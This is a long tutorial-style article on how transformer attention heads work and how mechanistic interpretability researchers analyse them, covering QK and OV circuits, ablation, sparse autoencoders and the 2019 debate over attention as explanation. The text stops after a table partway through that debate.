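# Attention patterns in mechanistic circuit analysis of transformers

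## What an attention head computes

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The central part of a transformer is the attention head, a small unit that takes information from some positions in a text and adds it at another. For each text, every head produces a table of numbers, called the attention pattern, that records how much each position drew on each of the others.

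Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the computations inside a trained network well enough to predict what the network will do. They often study attention patterns because these are easy to record and many seem meaningful. Interpreting the patterns takes some knowledge of the rest of the transformer.

### From text to a running vector

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into these tokens, which do not always match whole words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the name "Ralph", which is a single token when it has a space in front but splits into "R" and "alph" when it doesn't, as at the start of a paragraph. Tokens have numbered positions, and at every position the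 model gives each vocabulary entry a probability of coming next.

The model first looks up a vector for each token, a list of 512 numbers in the original transformer and of thousands in large models. This vector doesn't depend on the token's position, so the model has to encode word order separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a second vector built from sine and cosine waves. Meta's open-weight Llama models instead take the vectors that the heads compare and rotate each one by an angle that depends on its token's position.

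From then on each position has a running vector, the residual stream. The network is a stack of layers (96 of them in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020), and each layer has several attention heads followed by an MLP layer. None of these parts replaces the running vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the heads + output of the MLP layer

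At any depth, a token's residual stream is its starting vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one component writes to it stays available to every later component unless something cancels it.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, which many papers call the "feed-forward layer", processes each position separately. In the original design, it expands the vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and shrinks the result back to 512. It can transform information already at a position, but it can't bring in information from other positions. Only attention heads can do that, and their patterns matter because tokens at earlier positions can affect a prediction only through them.

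After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) turns the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Logits can be positive or negative, and only the differences between them affect the probabilities.

Since the final vector is a sum, a logit is a sum too. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write it as one contribution from each head, one from each MLP layer and one from the token's starting vector. But modern models rescale the vector to a standard length before each block and again before the final matrix, so the sum holds only if one treats that last rescaling as fixed.

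### One head, step by step

Take one head, and a position i at which the model is about to make a prediction. Call the residual stream vector there x_i, after the rescaling just mentioned, and call the vectors at the other positions x_j. The head has four matrices, whose entries training has fixed. Three of them turn each x into a query, a key and a value, all much shorter than x itself (64 numbers against 512 in the original):

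q_i = W_Q x_i,  k_j = W_K x_j,  v_j = W_V x_j

The names "query", "key" and "value" suggest a database lookup, which compares a search term (the query) with a list of labels (the keys) and returns the contents (the value) stored under the matching label. An attention head instead returns a weighted average of all the values.

To compare a query with a key, the head takes their dot product: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of the lists, gives the attention score:

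s_ij = (q_i · k_j) / √d

Vaswani and colleagues divide the dot product by √d to keep its variance from growing with d. If the entries of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, its standard deviation is 8. They suspected that the softmax of numbers that large has gradients close to zero, which would slow training. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1.

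Next comes the causal mask. During training the model makes its predictions for all positions of a text at once, with the whole text as input, so it could get each answer by copying it from the following position. To prevent this, the head replaces the score of every position after i with minus infinity. A softmax over the scores then gives the attention weights:

A_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii))

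Masked positions drop out of this formula because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. Suppose the scores from the third position of a text to positions 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give the same weights. An attention weight therefore measures how well a position matches relative to the other unmasked positions, not in absolute terms. The weights add up to 1 even when no position is a good match.

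What remains is to move something. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds them up, and uses its fourth matrix to bring the result back to the full width of the residual stream:

r_i = A_i1 v_1 + A_i2 v_2 + … + A_ii v_i

h_i = W_O r_i

The model then adds h_i to the residual stream at position i, and the head's work there is over. Vaswani and colleagues write everything up to the last matrix in one line, with the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of three matrices:

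Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

"Attention Is All You Need" describes concatenating the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiplying the result by one large output matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result as running the heads separately and adding their outputs, so each head can be studied on its own. This form also shows that W_Q and W_K affect only the attention weights, while W_V and W_O affect only what the head moves. The products W_QK and W_OV make this split explicit.

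### Reading the table

The weights A_ij for all pairs of positions make up the attention pattern. Here is one for a five-token text, with invented numbers:

| Position that attends | The | dog | chased | its | tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| chased | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| its | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 |
| tail | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

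Each row of the attention pattern corresponds to a position that receives information, and each column to a position that supplies it. The weights in each row add up to 1, and the causal mask sets those above the diagonal to zero. Researchers usually draw the pattern as a grid of coloured squares, with brighter squares for larger weights.

The 1.00 in the top left corner is uninformative, because the first position can attend only to itself. The most noticeable weight is the 0.70 in the row for "its", under "dog", which might suggest that this head connects a possessive with its owner. Vaswani and colleagues printed real patterns like this from the fifth of six layers of their translation model, where two heads attended very sharply from the word "its". They described the heads as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", which means working out what a pronoun refers to. The word "apparently"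 was appropriate because the attention patterns were their only evidence.

The labels are also easy to misread. The row for "its" is relevant to predicting the token after "its", so it could help explain why the model predicted "tail", while the row for "tail" is relevant to the token after that. The heading "dog" refers to a position more than a word, because by the time a head in a middle layer runs, the residual stream there also holds what earlier layers have added, some of it about other tokens.

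### Circuits, ablation and patching

One head is a small part of a model. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, count between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers in the models they study, none of which is large by current standards. To explain a behaviour, researchers look for a circuit. One can draw a model as a diagram in which every head and MLP layer is a node, with an arrow from one node to another wherever the second can read from the residual stream what the first wrote there. A circuit is a small part of that diagram that is causally responsible for a given behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. (The terms "QK circuit" and "OV circuit" use the word more narrowly, for the two halves of a single head.)

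To show that a component is causally responsible for a prediction, researchers have to intervene on it. The simplest way is ablation, in which they remove the component's output and measure how much the prediction changes. They can either set the output to zero or replace it with its average over many inputs. Setting it to zero is cruder because later layers may never have received a zero vector at that point, and Ferrando and colleagues warn that this kind of ablation can push the model away from its natural range of activations. Some of the damage may then come from the unusual input to later layers rather than from the loss of the component's contribution.

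Patching avoids much of this by using an activation the model actually produced. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect and call for different answers, saves a component's activation from one run, and inserts it into the other. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, the inserted activation flips the model's answer from "Italy" to "France", so that component must have carried information that distinguishes the two inputs. In ordinary patching, the change spreads through all later layers, while path patching confines it to one route, such as the one from a head directly to the logits rather than through an MLP layer.

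When a researcher knocks out one component, later ones sometimes compensate (an effect called self-repair), so a small change in the output does not prove that the component contributed nothing.

A large ablation effect also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Li and Subramani extracted circuits for six tasks in five models, using two automated methods. The components shared by most examples of a task made up a median of 88.6 percent of each example's circuit with the first method and 78.4 percent with the second, so the circuits were stable. But they were not very task-specific. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit with the first method, and by 5.4 points more with the second. Circuits for different tasks shared most of their components, largely MLP layers. A set of components can thus pass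 the ablation test because the model uses it for every task, in which case it explains little about the one being studied.

### Features

Engineers designed the heads and MLP layers, whereas "features" is researchers' term for what the numbers in the residual stream represent. A feature is a recognisable property, such as "this text is in French", that the model represents as a direction in its activation space. The field has no settled definition of a feature, and Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that satisfying formal definitions remain elusive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses, which seems the safest interpretation.

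Features are hard to find because they do not correspond to single neurons. One neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as only a few are active at a time.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that researchers train to undo this packing. It takes an activation vector h from the model and computes from it a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero. From z it then tries to rebuild h. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) gives the two steps as

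z = f(W_e h + b_e),  ĥ = g(W_d z + b_d)

where ĥ is the rebuilt vector, f and g are simple functions, and training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to make ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse. Each entry of z is a candidate feature. To find out what it stands for, researchers look at the texts on which it is most active.

Reconstructing a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which other researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of a sparse autoencoder with 16 million entries. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

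### What a bright cell might explain

Sharkey and colleagues (2025) caution that studying attention patterns can often mislead. If the model in the example does predict "tail" after "its", the 0.70 under "dog" in the table looks like an explanation for that prediction. Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention, as a side benefit, "could yield more interpretable models".

The head multiplied the value vector from the position of "dog" by this weight before adding it to the other weighted value vectors. But the table doesn't show what that vector contained or how later layers used it, so a high attention weight doesn't by itself explain why the model gave its answer.

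## Separating where a head attends from what it moves

In the five-token table, the query and key matrices set the attention weight of 0.70 from "its" to "dog", and the value and output matrices set what information moved from "dog" to "its". Elhage and colleagues combine each pair into a single matrix.

### Two matrices in place of four

Take the attention score first. Writing out the query as W_Q x_i and the key as W_K x_j gives

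s_ij = (W_Q x_i)ᵀ (W_K x_j) / √d = x_iᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) x_j / √d

The product in the second bracket is the same for every text, because training has fixed both of its factors. One can therefore multiply it out once and treat it as a single matrix:

W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K,  s_ij = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j / √d

An expression of this kind is a bilinear form, meaning that it takes two vectors, returns one number, and is linear in each vector separately. Doubling x_j doubles the score, and if x_j is the sum of two parts, the score is the sum of the two parts' separate scores. Because the residual stream is itself a sum, researchers can use this second property to trace a score back to the earlier heads, or the pairs of features, that produced it. W_QK is generally not symmetric, so the order of the vectors matters, and the score from "its" to "dog" can differ from the score from "dog" to "its".

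The output simplifies in the same way. The attention weights are plain numbers, so the output matrix can move inside the sum:

h_i = W_O (A_i1 W_V x_1 + … + A_ii W_V x_i) = A_i1 W_OV x_1 + … + A_ii W_OV x_i

where W_OV = W_O W_V. McCormick (2025), in *Patterns and Messages*, a tutorial series on attention, gives the vector W_OV x_j the name "message". It is what position j would contribute to any position that attended to it with a weight of 1, and it is the same whichever position attends. One could compute the messages of all positions before knowing a single attention weight. The pattern then settles only the proportions in which the head mixes them.

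Elhage and colleagues write an attention head as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_OV) x. The symbol ⊗ means that A mixes vectors across positions, while W_OV transforms each vector separately. They call the computation that produces A the QK circuit and the computation through W_OV the OV circuit.

Researchers use the merged form only for analysis, not to run models, because it is larger. At the size of the original transformer, W_QK has 512 × 512 = 262,144 entries, while W_Q and W_K together have 65,536.

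### Why both matrices have low rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. A 512 × 512 matrix can have rank up to 512, but W_QK has rank at most 64, because W_K reduces each residual vector to 64 numbers before the comparison. The score can't depend on anything those 64 numbers leave out, so x_j could change in at least 448 independent directions without altering any key. The same limit applies to the query side and to W_OV, which reads from at most 64 directions of the residual stream and writes to at most 64.

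Elhage and colleagues write that a head is typically between a tenth and a hundredth as wide as the residual stream, so many heads can work in the same stream without interfering with one another.

Because W_QK and W_OV are low rank, the directions W_QK uses to find a position may differ from the directions W_OV reads there. For example, a head could attend from "its" to "dog" because "dog" is a noun that might own something, but move only the information that the noun is singular. The attention pattern would look the same if the head moved the identity of the animal instead.

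### Why a query or a key means nothing by itself

It is tempting to study the queries and keys directly, since they are the vectors the head compares. But their entries are largely arbitrary. Take any invertible 64 × 64 matrix M, replace W_Q by M W_Q, and replace W_K by (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K. The two changes cancel in the product:

(M W_Q)ᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ Mᵀ (M⁻¹)ᵀ W_K = W_Qᵀ W_K

Every query and key now contains different numbers, but the attention scores are unchanged. Similarly, replacing W_V with M W_V and W_O with W_O M⁻¹ leaves the head's output unchanged.

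In the simplest case, multiplying every query by a constant, such as ten, and dividing every key by it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the gradients for W_Q and W_K, which measure how sensitive the model's error is to those weights, nevertheless scale in opposite directions. A ranking of heads by gradient size can therefore differ between two models that compute exactly the same function, and so can a ranking by query length.

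Elhage and colleagues describe query, key, value and residual stream vectors as lacking a privileged basis, which means that nothing in the architecture makes their individual coordinates meaningful. An attention pattern does have a privileged basis, because each of its entries belongs to a particular pair of positions. This is one reason patterns are much easier to look at than those vectors.

A theorem that Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) restate in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* shows that, for the basic form of attention, rewriting a head without changing what it does also leaves W_QK and W_OV unchanged. If two attention layers give the same output on every input, they have the same number of heads, and reordering the heads and applying matrices like M turns one layer into the other. The theorem assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads in a layer share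 the same W_QK, which holds for almost every setting of the weights. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) likewise treats the separate matrices as redundant coordinates, since the output depends on the values only through the product W_O W_V.

### Holding the pattern fixed

One objection to treating the two circuits as separate is that both start from the same residual vectors, so changing a word in the text changes the attention pattern and the messages.

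Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to separate where a head attends from what it moves. The model runs twice. On the first run, every head's attention pattern is recorded. On the second, the heads use the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, so W_Q and W_K have no effect. The only non-linear steps in a head are those that compute its pattern, where the score multiplies two residual vectors together and the softmax exponentiates the scores. With the pattern frozen, each head takes a fixed weighted average and applies a fixed matrix, which is a linear map. In an attention-only model, ignoring normalisation, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the heads are still linear but the MLP layers are not.

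Suppose one swaps "dog" for "cat" while holding the pattern fixed, in a head of the first layer. The head's output at "its" changes by exactly

0.70 × W_OV (x_cat − x_dog)

Without freezing, the weight might also have fallen from 0.70 to, say, 0.55, and the other weights in the row would have grown to make up the difference. The total change would then combine the effect of the shifted weights with the effect that passes through W_OV. Freezing isolates the second effect, so researchers also use it when they draw attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another in a single run.

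The two circuits are mathematically separate, but they can still be related. McCormick quotes a summary of the 2021 framework that describes them as "largely independent" computations. Any W_QK could in principle be paired with any W_OV, but training adjusts both at once, and a head that reliably finds names is more likely to be useful if it also moves information about names. A frozen pattern also doesn't explain why the head attended where it did, and answering that requires examining W_QK.

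### A worked example

A toy model with a three-word vocabulary, "red", "green" and "blue", illustrates the separation. Each word's residual vector has a 1 in that word's coordinate and 0 in the other two. The text is "red green blue", and at the third position, the head's scores are 3 for "red", 1 for "green" and 0 for "blue".

The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Let each coordinate of the head's output be the amount it adds to the logit of the corresponding word. Here is what happens with three different choices of W_OV:

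| What W_OV does | Weights on red, green, blue | Added to the logits of red, green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every vector | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | +1.69, +0.23, +0.08 |
| Doubles every vector and reverses its sign | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | −1.69, −0.23, −0.08 |
| Turns "green" into ten times "blue" and sends the other two to zero | 0.844, 0.114, 0.042 | 0, 0, +1.14 |

The attention pattern is the same in every case. With the doubling matrix, the head raises the logit for another "red", and reversing the matrix's sign makes the head lower it. With the matrix in the last row, the head raises the logit for "blue" because "green" is in the text, and the 84 percent of its attention that goes to "red" has no effect.

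One can also keep W_OV and change the scores, so that the head attends to something else but still copies whatever it attends to. With the doubling matrix and scores of 0, 1 and 3, the weights become 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844, and the head adds 0.08, 0.23 and 1.69 to the three logits.

### Reading a one-layer model from its weights

In this toy model, each coordinate stood for a word, so one could read the effect of attending to a word directly from W_OV. In a real model, the coordinates of the residual stream don't stand for words. Elhage and colleagues restore the link to tokens by multiplying W_OV by the embedding W_E, which turns tokens into vectors at the start of the network, and the unembedding W_U at the end.

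They studied small models with a single layer of attention heads and no MLP layer. If t_j stands for the token at position j, written as a list with a single 1 in the place of that vocabulary entry, the logits at position i are

W_U W_E t_i + the sum, over all heads and all positions j up to i, of A_ij W_U W_OV W_E t_j

The term W_U W_E t_i is the direct path, which takes a token from embedding to unembedding without passing through a head. It depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow others, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Everything the model does with earlier tokens is in the sum over heads.

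Each head then comes down to two tables, with a row and a column for every entry in the vocabulary:

- W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E gives the score, before division by √d, from any present token to any earlier token.
- W_U W_OV W_E gives the effect that attending to any token has on the logit of every possible next token.

One can compute a head's QK and OV tables from the weights without running the model on any text. A large entry in each table that shares the same earlier token makes up what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, which consists of an earlier token, the present token, and a next token whose probability the head changes. In one of their examples, "Israel" followed by any amount of text and then "K" raises the probability of "nes", as in Knesset, Israel's parliament.

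Most of the skip-trigrams they found were forms of copying, in which a head attends back to a token that could plausibly come next and raises that token's probability. The name "Ralph" from the discussion of tokenizers is a subtler example. After the fragment "R", some heads attend back to the complete word " Ralph", with its leading space, and raise the probability of "alph".

The tables have practical drawbacks. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers read mainly the largest ones. An entry near zero may only mean that another head already does the same job. The QK table also leaves out positional information, which the models in the study add to the queries and keys. It therefore explains little about the few heads that attend mainly by position, for example to the present or previous token.

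The strength of a skip-trigram also varies with the rest of the text. The OV table gives a token's effect at full attention, but the weight the token receives depends on every other token in the text, through the softmax. If the toy text had a fourth word before "blue", with a score of 5, the weight on "red" would fall from 0.844 to 0.117 even though its own score was still 3. A list of three-token rules with fixed strengths therefore can't fully describe a one-layer model.

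### The "keep in mind" error

Splitting a three-token rule into two tables has a drawback, which Elhage and colleagues illustrate with the phrases "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". A head that has learned both phrases attends back to "keep" when the present token is "in" or "at". In either case, it raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay".

The trouble is that the OV table has only one column for "keep". Whatever the head writes when it attends there, it writes regardless of whether the present token is "in" or "at". Say the weight on "keep" is 0.5 in both cases, and full attention to "keep" would add 2 to the logit of "mind" and 2 to that of "bay". Then the head adds 1 to each of these:

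| Present token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | +1 | +1 |
| at | +1 | +1 |

Whatever its weights, a head that makes both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" more likely also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues compare the head to a function of three tokens that must have the form f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c), where a is the earlier token, b the present one and c the next. To raise both correct phrases, the attention weights from "in" and "at" to "keep" must be positive, and so must the effects of "keep" on "mind" and "bay". All four products are then positive, including those for the two wrong phrases.

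Two heads could avoid this error by dividing the phrases between them. The direct path could also make "bay" less likely after "in", but it would do so in every text, with or without "keep". Elhage and colleagues think the model probably still benefits overall, since the correct phrases also become more likely. They found many similar errors in the heads they studied, but did not measure how much this one reduces accuracy.

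Attending to "keep" is correct after both "in" and "at", and the fault is visible only in what the head writes.

### A test for copying

Since copying is so common, Elhage and colleagues wanted to detect it without reading billions of entries. Their test uses eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so:

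M v = λ v

The full OV table, W_U W_OV W_E, maps a combination of tokens to changes in the logits of those same tokens. A positive eigenvalue therefore corresponds to a group of tokens, such as plural nouns, that raise one another's logits when the head attends to them. A head that copies should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many positive as negative ones, and many that are complex.

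The matrix products AB and BA have the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can reorder the factors and work with a 64 × 64 matrix instead of the 50,000 × 50,000 table, which needs much less computation.

By this test, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying to a significant degree, which agreed with what the researchers saw when they inspected the tables by hand. They regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying but not as proof, and a two-token example shows why:

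| | Attending to A | Attending to B |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the logit of A | −1 | +2 |
| Change to the logit of B | −3 | +4 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to A lowers the logit of A. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. One could instead inspect the diagonal, or count how often attending to a token raises its own logit more than any other. Elhage and colleagues also found evidence of copying with these measures, but they did not consider any of them a complete definition. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy gender, number or tense from nearby words, a kind of copying that no token-by-token test would fully capture.

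Some heads attend mostly to the present token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV. Elhage and colleagues suggest that these heads may delete information from the residual stream by writing its negative. Their attention patterns would look much like those of heads that strengthen the same information.

### Scores from different queries

A large score in the QK table is hard to interpret on its own because the softmax compares scores only within one row. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that scores are not comparable between queries and that there is no clearly right way to normalise them.

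Biases complicate matters further. Many models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, add a constant vector to every query and another to every key. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, expand the dot product with these included. In the notation used here, with b_Q and b_K for the two constants, it becomes

q_i · k_j = x_iᵀ W_QK x_j + x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b_Qᵀ b_K

The two terms without x_j are the same for every position the head could attend to, so they cancel in the softmax. The remaining bias term, b_Qᵀ W_K x_j, adds more to the scores of some source positions than others, whatever the current token is, so W_QK alone can't always account for where a head attends.

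### What modern architectures change

Rotary position encoding, the method in the Llama models that rotates queries and keys according to their positions, puts an extra matrix between W_Q and W_K:

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ R_(i−j) W_K x_j / √d

R_(i−j) rotates the 64 coordinates in 32 pairs. Each pair rotates by an angle proportional to the distance between the two positions, with a different constant of proportionality for each pair. In effect, the head has a different W_QK for every distance. Two identical residual vectors, one 3 tokens back and the other 300, can receive quite different scores.

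The rotation also removes much of the arbitrariness of queries and keys. An M that mixes pairs with different speeds no longer cancels, because R comes between the queries and keys. Tran and colleagues show that only matrices that rotate and rescale each pair separately still cancel. For a head of width 64, this reduces the number of free parameters from 4,096 to 64. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make models easier to compress, leaves the query-key side alone because of the same restriction. So with rotary encoding it does make sense to ask which pair of coordinates a head relies on, since a fast pair is sensitive to small changes in distance and a slow one is not. The rotation does not affect W_OV.

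Layer normalisation complicates both circuits, because the vectors x in all these formulas are residual vectors after rescaling. It subtracts the average of a vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies learned weights and offsets. Elhage and colleagues fold all of this into the neighbouring matrices except the division, whose size depends on the whole vector. On the query side, the division scales a whole row of scores, which makes the attention weights sharper or flatter. On the source side, it scales both the key and the message. An earlier layer can therefore change a head's scores by writing in a direction that W_QK ignores, because this lengthens the vector and the division then shrinks its other components.

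Many recent models also share matrices between heads to save memory, because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Low-Rank Key Value Attention* (2026) describes the two standard methods. Multi-query attention gives all the heads in a layer one set of keys and values, while grouped-query attention gives one set to each group of heads. The split into W_QK and W_OV still works. Each head keeps its own W_Q and W_O, so two heads in a group can attend to different positions and write different things. But they choose between positions using the same 64-number key for each token, and what they move comes from the same 64-number value.

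Heads in the same group share a key, so their queries use the same coordinates and can be compared directly, which is not true of heads with separate keys. When *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) aligns the weights of two models before combining them, it therefore has to find a single rotation for all the queries in a group and their common key.

### Several functions in one head

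Even a complete W_QK may not correspond to one rule for where to attend. Ahmad and colleagues divide it further with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W_QK = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄ u₆₄ v₆₄ᵀ

The u vectors are at right angles to one another, as are the v vectors, and the singular values σ give the size of each piece. Before division by √d, the score is a sum of 64 contributions, and the k-th is σ_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j). This contribution is large when the present position has a large component along u_k and the source position has a large component along v_k. The decomposition depends only on the product W_QK, so the arbitrary choice of M doesn't affect it. Ahmad and colleagues extend the matrix to include the biases before decomposing it.

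They applied the method to both circuits of every head in GPT-2 small and to its MLP layers. They gave each singular value a multiplier between 0 and 1, and trained the multipliers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while switching off as many directions as possible. One task used sentences such as "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", where the answer is "Jerry". With about 9 percent of the directions left, accuracy on this task was 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model.

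They found directions with distinct roles inside head 6 of layer 9 (counting from zero), which earlier work had identified as important for this task. Direction 7 separates people from actions. Its contribution averaged +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". The head divides by √64 before the softmax, so this gap of about 8 becomes a difference of about 1, which multiplies a name's weight relative to a verb's by about 2.7. Direction 28 also responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one example, its contribution was 5.22 for the first "Kevin" and 2.07 for the second. Direction 1, the largest, responds almost only to the first token of the text, whatever it is.

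All three contributions go into the same score, so the head's attention pattern shows only their combined effect. High attention to the first name in a sentence, for example, could come partly from each of them.

The evidence for these roles is still thin. Ahmad and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small and concede that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions match the functions a head has learned. The decomposition makes its directions perpendicular by construction, but there is no obvious reason for a model's functions to be perpendicular. Their claim that pruning does little harm also holds better for some tasks than for others. After they removed over 95 percent of the directions on a task about choosing a later year, the reduced model's exact-match score was only 0.33.

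## Why an attention weight is not an importance score

People often read an attention pattern as a ranking of how much each token caused the model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, quote a 2016 paper that calls attention "an important way to explain the workings of neural models", and they list many others that assume the same.

The claim that attention weights measure importance can be tested. If a token's importance is how much the prediction would change without it, then removing tokens with large weights should change the prediction more than removing tokens with small ones. Three groups ran tests of this kind in 2019. Most of their models were small text classifiers built on recurrent networks, not transformers, so their numbers are now of historical interest. Their arguments still matter because an attention weight in a transformer can differ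 even more from its effect on the prediction.

### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace worked mainly with a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer averages these vectors, using one weight per word, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. Each text therefore has one list of weights, whereas in a transformer it has a table of weights for every head. The tasks included sorting film reviews into positive and negative, identifying diabetes from hospital discharge notes, and answering questions about news articles.

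They first compared the ranking of words by attention weight with two other rankings. One used gradients, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in each word's input. The other, leave-one-out, deleted each word in turn and recorded how far the prediction moved. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair the same way and around 0 when they are unrelated. On long film reviews, the average τ was 0.37 between attention and gradients and about 0.30 between attention and leave-one-out. On posts about hockey and baseball, the average τ between attention and gradients was only 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

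The recurrent network seems to be much of the reason. When Jain and Wallace replaced it with a simple encoder that processes every word separately, τ between attention and gradients rose to about 0.65 on the film reviews and from 0.17 to 0.84 on one question-answering task. They suspect that a recurrent network spreads information between words before the attention layer runs, so a weight on the vector at "waste" is not really a weight on the word "waste". Transformers also mix information between tokens, so their attention weights may have the same problem.

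In their other experiments, Jain and Wallace changed only the attention weights. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling the weights changed this output by a median of 0.006. They also searched for "adversarial" weights, which differ as much as possible from the original ones while moving the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). For this review they found weights that emphasised "was" and still gave 0.01. They found such weights for many texts in every dataset. One exception was the notes of patients whom the model classed as diabetic, where changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because a few words give the diagnosis away.

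Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested the weaker claim that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors contain. Their classifiers sorted texts into five or ten categories. To remove a vector, they set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to add up to 1, and reran the final layer.

Removing the vector with the largest attention weight usually had a bigger effect than removing a random one, which is some evidence that the weights reflect importance. But in Serrano and Smith's main model, which attends to whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted category for 84 to 90 percent of the texts, depending on the dataset. This surprised them, because most of these texts had ten sentences or fewer.

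Serrano and Smith then removed vectors one at a time, in a fixed order, until the predicted category changed. Starting with the largest attention weights often took fewer removals than a random order. It took more removals than ordering by the gradient with respect to each weight. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order did. In models without an encoder, attention weights did about as well as gradients or better, which fits what Jain and Wallace found with their simple encoder. Serrano and Smith note that they did not test the multi-head dot-product attention that transformers use.

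Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had picked new weights separately for each text, without using the parameters that normally compute them, so no trained model had produced those weights. A classifier with two categories also reduces a film review, which averages 179 tokens, to a single number. More than one set of weights would be expected to give that number, and finding another set does not make the original explanation false.

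"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether the tasks needed attention by freezing every weight at the same value. The F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) fell from 0.964 to 0.960 on a news dataset and from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes. We therefore learn little from scrambling the weights on the news task, since the model hardly uses them there.

To search for alternatives more fairly, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete models to give the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, though the weights were less extreme than those of Jain and Wallace. They then tested how useful each set of weights was to a much simpler model, which processes each word with no access to its neighbours and has to combine the words with weights that the researchers impose. These were the F1 scores on two sets of hospital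 notes and two of film reviews:

| Weights in the simpler model | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
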